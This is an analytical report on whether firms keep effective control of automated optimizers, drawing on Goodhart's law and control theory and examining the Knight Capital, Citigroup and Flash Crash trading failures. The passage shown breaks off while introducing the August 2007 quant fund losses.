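# Do companies control the optimization systems they deploy at scale?

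## What would it mean for a company to control an optimizer?

Companies hand many small decisions to software. A broker's program decides how many shares to sell in the next minute, an advertising platform's program picks the ad beside a news story, and a social network's program orders the posts each time someone opens the app. People rarely review these decisions individually because there are too many and they happen too fast. Customers, regulators and executives still tend to assume somebody at the company understands the software and can steer it. Testing that assumption requires a definition of control and some vocabulary.

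### Optimizers, objectives and proxy metrics

An optimizer is an automated system that chooses actions to raise a measured quantity, called its objective. A small example is a program that tests several headlines on a web page and then favours whichever draws the most clicks. Its objective is the number of clicks. The publisher probably wants something else, such as readers who still subscribe next year, but nobody can measure next year's subscriptions when the program must pick a headline. Clicks serve as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of what the company wants but cannot measure directly.

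Execution algorithms, ad auctions and ranking systems all fit this description, though not equally well. An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market according to a rule. A pension fund that offered a million shares at once would push down the price it gets, so the software might sell one share for every ten that other people trade until the order is complete. In a simple version like this, the designer did most of the optimizing beforehand by choosing the one-in-ten ratio, and the program only carries out the rule.

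An ad auction fills a slot in a fraction of a second, using the advertisers' bids and the platform's predictions. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2.00 per click and the platform predicts a 1% chance that this viewer will click, while a game maker bids $0.50 and the platform predicts 5%. The shoe ad is worth an expected 2 cents to the platform and the game ad 2.5 cents, so the game maker wins despite bidding a quarter as much. Neither the game maker nor the platform's staff chose to show that ad to that viewer.

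A ranking system scores candidate posts, videos or ads for one user and shows the highest-scoring ones. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray) describes the usual stages. Automated filters remove forbidden items, a fast, rough model cuts the remainder to about 500 candidates, a slower model scores each one, and a last step rearranges the list for variety. The score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will like, comment, share and so on. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30, while another with chances of 5% and 4% scores 0.45 and ranks first. If a comment counts only 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.13, and the order reverses.

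These systems also differ in how visible their errors are. A trading error can show up as lost money within minutes, and the firm cannot simply reverse a completed trade. A ranking error may not show up at all, because the metric the company tracks can keep rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse.

### Learned systems and fixed rules

Some optimizers follow rules that people wrote, and others derive their behaviour from data. Facebook's feed has been both. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used in 2010, which combined a user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and the item's age. Engineers programmed the closeness score and set the weights for photos, text and other types by hand. Machine learning later took over the central task of predicting what each user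 would respond to.

The shift has since gone further. X reports in the documentation for its 2026 ranking code that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving a single large model to predict engagement from each user's history. The final score is still a weighted combination of the model's predictions. Thorburn and colleagues note that a company may set such weights by hand or let another algorithm choose them to raise a broader metric such as retention. Systems are therefore learned to different degrees, so it is useful to ask which parts a person still sets.

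An engineer can in principle read the code of a system with fixed rules and work out what it will do with any input, but a learned system may have no line of code that explains a given behavior. Narayanan recalls that Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race. Netflix replied, truthfully, that it never asks for race, but a model that personalizes by viewing history can reproduce racial categories without anyone intending it.

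Companies can also lose control of systems that do not learn. Some well-known trading failures, including Knight Capital's in 2012, involved software that followed fixed rules. Even when people could read the code, nobody may have done so, or the code may run in a situation its programmers did not have in mind.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy metric that tracks a goal well can stop tracking it once an optimizer targets it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Central banks in several countries had targeted a metric that moved with inflation, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that the relationship then broke down in most cases. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern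 gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a video site and wants satisfied viewers, but it measures clicks. The site has 1,000 videos, of which 450 are dull, 450 are good, 90 are excellent, and 10 are clickbait with lurid thumbnails and no substance. For every 100 people who see its thumbnail, a dull video gets 2 clicks and satisfies 1 viewer, a good one gets 6 clicks and satisfies 4, an excellent one gets 10 clicks and satisfies 8, and a clickbait one gets 15 clicks and satisfies 1.

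| What the site shows | Clicks per 100 people | Satisfied viewers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked at random | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| The 100 most clicked | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| The 10 most clicked | 15.0 | 1.0 |

Mild selection by clicks more than doubles satisfaction. A team that tested it would have good evidence for selecting more strongly, but stronger selection pushes satisfaction below where it started. Clicks rise at every step, so a team tracking only clicks would miss the decline.

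Whether this happens depends on the gap between measure and goal. In the example, the gap is 1 or 2 viewers per 100 for 990 of the videos and 14 for the other ten, and selecting hard on clicks picks out exactly those ten. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved more generally that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of these gaps. Long tails, in which rare but very large gaps occur, favour Goodhart's law. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the strong form as the case where the goal falls to its minimum as the metric climbs, which happens in the bottom row of the table. The same formalization includes a case with no Goodhart effect, where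 metric and goal stay correlated however hard the optimizer pushes. The law therefore describes a risk that a company can examine for a given metric.

The example also leaves out the people who make the videos. If the makers of the 90 excellent videos notice that clickbait wins and switch to it, even a random pick satisfies only about 2.4 viewers in 100, and no ranking can bring back the lost videos. Something similar happened at YouTube. Narayanan writes that it ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, that clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and that it then switched to expected watch time. That was a real correction, although watch time is also a proxy.

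### Five tests of effective control

In this report, a company has effective control of an optimizer if it can specify what the system pursues, predict its behaviour, detect when it goes wrong, stop or correct it in time, and get the decision to do so made. This definition is the report's own. A company can have some of these five abilities and lack others.

| Test | What the company must be able to do | How the video site could fail |
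|---|---|---|
| Specify | Express what it wants in a form the software can pursue | It has a number for clicks and none for satisfaction |
| Predict | Say beforehand how the system will behave, including after a change | Engineers raise a weight to promote tutorials and promote quarrels |
| Detect | Notice when the behaviour departs from what it wants | Its dashboard tracks only clicks |
| Intervene | Stop or correct the system before the harm is done | A repair takes two weeks and the harm takes two days |
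| Decide | Get someone with authority to act on what staff know | Analysts report the fault and no manager owns it |

Detection and intervention come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes. Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, a founding paper from 1960, starts from the requirement that an operator be able to change some quantities, such as the position of a car's steering wheel, and measure the resulting behaviour, such as the car's speed. A state is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring the system from that state to the desired one in a finite time. A system is completely observable if its internal state can be worked out from measurements of its output over a finite time.

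In one of Kalman's examples, a single input drives two identical processes, and their outputs are added together. The operator can use the input to control the total but not the balance between the two processes. A team that ranks a feed with a single weight for comments has a similar problem, since raising that weight promotes friendly and hostile discussions together. Kalman's theorems do not apply to feeds, because they concern linear systems with known equations, and he described the results for non-linear systems as fragmentary. He also took the desired state as given, so his theory does not help a company specify a goal.

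W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, describes how many different disturbances a controller can cope with. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of available responses, V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs, all on a logarithmic scale. With twelve kinds of disturbance, four responses and no buffering, the best controller still leaves at least three different outcomes (12 ÷ 4), even if the goal is a single outcome. A company that responds to thousands of kinds of user behaviour by adjusting a handful of weights should expect some results it did not choose.

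People often cite a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web warns that this is not true in general, because it ignores the buffering term. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving at random more or less often. Crude safeguards can work for companies too. A kill switch, which halts a system at once, can be used without diagnosing the fault, though it also stops whatever the system was doing well.

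The tests of specifying and deciding draw most on the idea of meaningful human control, which arose in debates over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may lack the information, options or time to do more than press a button when a light goes on. One of the two necessary conditions they propose, tracking, requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and that it would have responded differently had those been different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Its good results were not evidence of control, because inspection showed that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

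Their tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver answers for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, responsibility for an automated system's failure may lead back past the operator to designers who did not properly understand what they had built. The test of deciding makes a related demand, that a company be organized so that somebody both knows enough and has the authority to act. Technical standards can leave this open. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers observing a system's state, transferring control and the cost of that transfer, but explicitly does not presuppose who or what is in charge.

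### Unable or unwilling

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. Likewise, the five tests measure only whether a company could get a different result, so a company that passes all of them may still do harm.

This requires distinguishing a company that cannot change a system from one that can but does not. Harm to society as a whole is a plausible case of the first kind. Platforms usually judge a change by an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Narayanan points out that if a ranking change damages an election, both groups live with the damage, so the test may show no difference. His account of Facebook in early 2021 looks like the second kind, because the company had a working remedy and chose a weaker one. It trained models on user surveys to identify posts that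 were "bad for the world" and demote them. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. In a third, intermediate case, a remedy exists and staff want it, but nobody can get a decision. Under the definition above, that counts as a failure of control.

The distinction leads to two opposed views of these systems. One is that their owners have lost control of them. Narayanan comes close to this view for social media. He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms, and cites Facebook's 2018 feed change, which he says did the opposite of what the company intended. He argues that the algorithms' basic logic is simple and that the surprises come from how it interacts with users and creators. In a simulation he ran, making a post 10% less likely to be seen hardly changed its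 reach, but making it 20% less likely cut its reach by a factor of ten.

The other view is that the systems do what their owners want, and that talk of lost control is an excuse. Engagement brings in revenue, and platforms deliberately remove friction so that users act on impulse. Narayanan grants that profit is part of the reason platforms have not done more, but not the whole reason, because their reputations have suffered and they have made internal efforts to improve.

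The two views predict different evidence. If companies have lost control of their systems, internal records should show that staff were surprised, that repairs failed and that the company itself suffered losses. If the systems serve their owners, the records should show that the company knew about the faults and that executives rejected repairs that had worked in testing. Each view could be right about different systems in the same company. Trading firms are a useful place to start because a firm that loses its own capital in a morning had a financial reason to prevent that result and did not want it.

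## How did Knight Capital and Citigroup lose control of their trading systems?

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning in 2012. Citigroup lost $48 million in 2022 after mistakenly selling $1.4 billion of shares. Both failures involved execution algorithms that followed fixed rules. Regulators later reconstructed both mornings in enough detail to identify which safeguards failed and which worked.

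### Old code on one of Knight's servers

Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble to 2003.

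In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter had added up the shares that child orders obtained and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, so nobody noticed that it would now send child orders without end if activated.

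Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part from its launch on 1 August 2012. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched the old function on. A "yes" would now send an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

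Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. As SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the open. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To understand the error, a reader would also have had to recognize the name of a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier.

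When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

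### Why Knight could not stop the orders

Senior staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened. PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, showed a large position building up in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit.

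The limit had no effect because no software enforced it. PMON displayed positions after the trades had happened, and it could not halt orders because Knight had not connected it to the systems that sent them. It raised no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. In heavy trading, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also mixed positions from several sources, which kept staff from quickly identifying the system responsible.

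SMARS had a price check that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The check did not cover orders for the opening auction that customers had sent before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of that kind. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

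The technology team therefore had to look for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Without the new code, the flag started Power Peg there too, and the number of runaway orders grew. Restoring the last version that ran safely is usually a sensible response when a failure follows an update, but Knight's earlier version had been safe only because nobody was using the flag.

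Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders even if no one had diagnosed the problem. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect it.

### How $58 million became $444 billion at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. Two British regulators investigated the resulting order: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order almost minute by minute.

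A tool the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepts either a basket's value in dollars or a number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the expected figure, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

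At 08:56 PTE opened a pop-up box with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks, which stop an order outright, produced 65 of the warnings, and soft blocks, which a trader can override, produced the rest. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without reading all the warnings. One of the soft blocks that triggered applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It couldn't state the basket's value without the missing market data, so its message, at the bottom of the list, reported only that the value could not be found. The broken feed had therefore disabled two checks on the basket's value. A second box then displayed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

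The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, where the trader had selected an algorithm to spread the sales over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| PTE passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7bn |
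| CitiSmart accepted | 284 | $189bn |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The PRA and the FCA give different headline figures because they measure the basket at different points. The PRA gives $196 billion, the value that left PTE. The FCA's press release says $255 billion was blocked and $189 billion was sent to the algorithm, because the FCA also counts as blocked the seven orders that CitiSmart refused for missing data or closed markets. The last two rows add up to about $1.4 billion less than $189 billion, a gap that matches the value of the shares Citigroup sold.

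Citigroup's hard blocks in London stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but there was no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The bank's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but Citigroup had never extended it to Europe. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup added the block in London on 13 May, eleven days after the error.

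The algorithm's slow pace also limited the damage. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Citigroup attributed the episode to an "individual error", Zawya reported. The PRA agrees that a typing mistake was the immediate cause but holds that the bank's controls should have caught it. Research on how people respond to warnings suggests that many competent people would have clicked through the same one, which supports the PRA's view.

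Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after receiving too many, especially when most turn out not to matter. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drug interactions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to compare two explanations: overload, in which people cannot sort the useful warnings from the useless ones, and desensitization, in which a warning loses its effect as people get used to it. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any one reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats. Their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as desensitization would predict. This favours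 overload, and a list of 711 messages is an extreme case of it.

Nobody has published comparable figures for Citigroup's traders, but an earlier incident suggests that they too dismissed warnings because they saw so many. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up about price limits and sent the order on. The warning was genuine, because a software release had applied the limits to the wrong kind of order. The trader explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently.

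One remedy is to make the important warnings impossible to override. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million hospital infusions on pumps with both hard and soft limits. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced fewer than a tenth of all alerts but 68% of the cases in which the system recorded a correction. The definitions inflate that share, since a hard limit forces the user either to reprogram the pump or to give up its safety software. Many of the overrides may also have been medically right. Citigroup's basket gives a cleaner comparison, because hard blocks in PTE stopped $248 billion of unwanted orders and soft blocks stopped none.

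The trader's reliance on one faulty field looks more like automation bias, the use of an automated cue as a substitute for checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 120 medical students in which each simulated case contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it 49% of the time without warning software, 8% of the time when the software flagged it, and 78% of the time when the software gave no warning about it. They therefore did worse with software that failed silently than with no software, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always consult the drug reference.

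Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

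Knight had never made it anybody's job to read the 97 emails. Its staff had not grown tired of an alarm or trusted a faulty one, so neither effect explains very well why they missed the messages.

Citigroup had staff whose job was to watch for errors like this one. The team that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave that morning, and at 08:48 it handed over to a desk that normally looked after outside clients. Eight minutes later that desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team used monitoring software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, which covered most of the value at stake. The risk team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had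 cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

At 09:07, the trader opened a risk screen to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's side of the trade. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

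Filters such as the risk team's tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions, in which analysts add exclusions to silence false alarms. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Some old exclusions may still be justified, but the pattern suggests that few people go back to check. Citigroup also left a change to one of its own thresholds unreviewed until after the incident. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage, and in March 2020, two years before the incident, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. At 15% the control suspended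 eight of the erroneous orders, and the FCA found that at 5% it would have suspended more.

### What the companies' own reviews had missed or found

In 2011, the year before Knight's failure, its compliance department worked with business and technology staff to assess the firm against a new SEC rule on market access, which required brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges. They listed the existing controls, confirmed that these worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

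An inventory of existing controls is poorly suited to finding missing ones. SMARS had no check on its output, so there was no such control to list or test. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to identify them. They spent much of their effort correcting the written description of the controls, which at first left out a whole trading group.

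Knight also had a warning from a different system in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated quotes from it when trading began on Monday, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement and a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, who ran its market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

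A reviewer could have asked Hawke's question without hindsight. No reviewer could have listed every way SMARS might fail, but one who supposed only that the router might send too many orders, for whatever reason, would have looked for a limit on its output and found none.

In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE, and warned that erroneous orders might reach the market as a result. The PRA wrote to banks the same month about the importance of automated blocks on large trades. In May 2021 a Citigroup router sent more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second, until staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank did. Four months earlier Citigroup had switched off some checks in the router because they duplicated checks elsewhere, and a software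 bug had also disabled the control against duplicate orders. As at Knight, a change to one part of the software had removed a safeguard in another, and no test had revealed it.

The PRA credits Citigroup with fixing a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had raised. But the bank still tested each system separately and never followed an order from entry to exchange, which might have shown how a missing price would affect later checks. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a €12.975 million fine on the bank's German arm, which had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

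### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Failed on one server: the old code had lost its instruction to stop | Partly passed: the algorithm pursued the order it received, but PTE accepted an absurd order |
| Predict | Failed: nobody had retested Power Peg, and removing the new code made matters worse | Partly passed: the algorithm behaved as expected, but nobody foresaw the effect of a missing price |
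| Detect | Failed: staff saw the position grow but could not find its source | Failed as an organization: both monitoring teams missed the error and the trader found it by chance |
| Intervene | Failed: orders continued for about 45 minutes | Partly passed: automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the basket, and the trader cancelled the rest |
| Decide | Failed: no procedure told staff when to disconnect the router | Failed before the incident, when London went without New York's block; passed once the trader saw the error |

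Knight's score on the last test is the least certain. The SEC does not describe anyone asking to disconnect SMARS and being refused, so the problem may have been more that staff didn't identify the fault than that they lacked the authority to act. Still, a firm with no plan for making such a decision cannot count on making it in time.

Knight is strong evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, rather than merely find it convenient to say so. Its staff were surprised, an attempted repair made the problem worse, and the firm paid for the error itself. Citigroup's case is more mixed because people inside the bank knew about some of the weaknesses, though nothing suggests that anyone wanted the result.

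Both companies had the technical means to prevent their failures. In New York, Citigroup was already using the block that would have prevented its failure. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, Knight already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Its order router had no similar control.

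## Can a firm control an algorithm that trades against other algorithms?

An execution algorithm can work exactly as designed, unlike Knight's faulty router, and still produce an outcome nobody chose, because many of the traders it deals with are also algorithms that respond to its orders. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss over the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No news about companies or the economy explains either movement.

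### A rule that sold faster as trading grew

That afternoon a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could have sold the contracts as a single block, handed the order to a broker or managed the sale itself. It used an execution algorithm instead. Its target each minute was to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

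Rules of this kind are common and sensible in principle. They use volume as a proxy for liquidity, a market's ability to absorb an order without a large change in price. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the algorithm's own sales can set off that kind of trading.

Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the algorithm does. In one case, investors buy the algorithm's contracts and keep them. In the other, fast traders buy the contracts and resell them to one another, so each contract changes hands ten times within the minute.

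| Minute | Algorithm sells (buyers keep the contracts) | Total volume | Algorithm sells (contracts change hands ten times) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

The algorithm's sales settle at about 989 contracts a minute when buyers keep the contracts. When fast traders resell them, it sells more than three times that many by the fourth minute, although nobody has changed its instructions and no additional investor wants to buy. Its sales would eventually level off at 9,000 a minute. If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), its sales would keep growing, because each contract sold would lead to the sale of more than one contract in the next minute.

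### The official account

Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, published a joint report on the crash five months later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length. The algorithm began selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. The first buyers included investors and high-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold little for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

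The high-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) describes them as passing contracts among themselves like a "hot potato". This raised the volume to which the algorithm was responding. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number that morning. The algorithm was still relying on volume after volume had stopped being a guide to liquidity.

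An automatic safeguard at the CME then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Many individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices, and some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled many of these trades.

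Bad prices cost the seller, Waddell & Reed, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, according to an estimate by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. NBC5 reported that the CFTC's chairman told Congress there was no suggestion the trader had done anything wrong.

### Was one order enough?

Many people doubted that one order, less than 4% of a day's E-mini trading, could move so large a market. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) calculate in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that the order would lower prices by 0.03% under the conventional assumption that selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 1%. Their own formula, which they calibrated on about 400,000 orders in individual shares, predicts a fall of 0.61%. The E-mini actually fell 5.12% in five minutes.

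Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed may account for the rest of the fall, though they call this part of their discussion speculative. In earlier months, two orders of similar size had taken five and six hours to complete, while this one took about 20 minutes. In a model where the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed, selling fifteen times faster raises the effect from 0.61% to about 9%, which is more than the market fell. If this is roughly right, the seller controlled what mattered most, since it could have set a slower pace or a minimum price.

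The high-frequency traders also behaved normally during the crash, although other critics blamed them for leaving the market. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade, including the account behind it, on the day of the crash and the three days before. They picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. The relationship between these accounts' trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were never going to absorb the 75,000 that the seller's algorithm had to sell.

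Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. Usually an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and quickly resells in another, which connects the seller to buyers elsewhere. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains that when arbitrage fails, a large seller reaches only the buyers in its own market. Prices for the same security on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This sequence fits the theory but does not prove it, since whatever drove out the arbitrageurs might also have driven out other buyers. The theory is also compatible with the official account if arbitrage spread the early selling and then failed.

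In a paper soon after the crash, CME Group maintained that its futures market had kept absorbing orders in an orderly way while the stock market was in crisis. The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with how few buy orders remained at 2:45.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. They alleged that his offers made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders for more than two hours before the Flash Crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in November 2016. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency trading, algorithmic finance and the Flash Crash*, notes that people still dispute whether his spoofing could have caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely. They examined the full list of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders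 as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship to later prices. The data fitted the official explanation better.

They also admit that nobody can rule out Sarao as a cause. Some trading program might have been written to detect orders like his, and outside researchers cannot see the specifications of the algorithms that were active that day. Trading firms have the same difficulty, because a firm can read and test its own code but not its competitors' code, which also affects the result. A firm can therefore fail the test of prediction without having made a programming error.

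### The same problem over several days in August 2007

Lo reports that in the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer model lost 10–30% of their value. The losses fell almost entirely on market-neutral funds, which buy shares their models rate highly and bet against those rated poorly, so that gains and losses from a move in the whole market should roughly cancel out.

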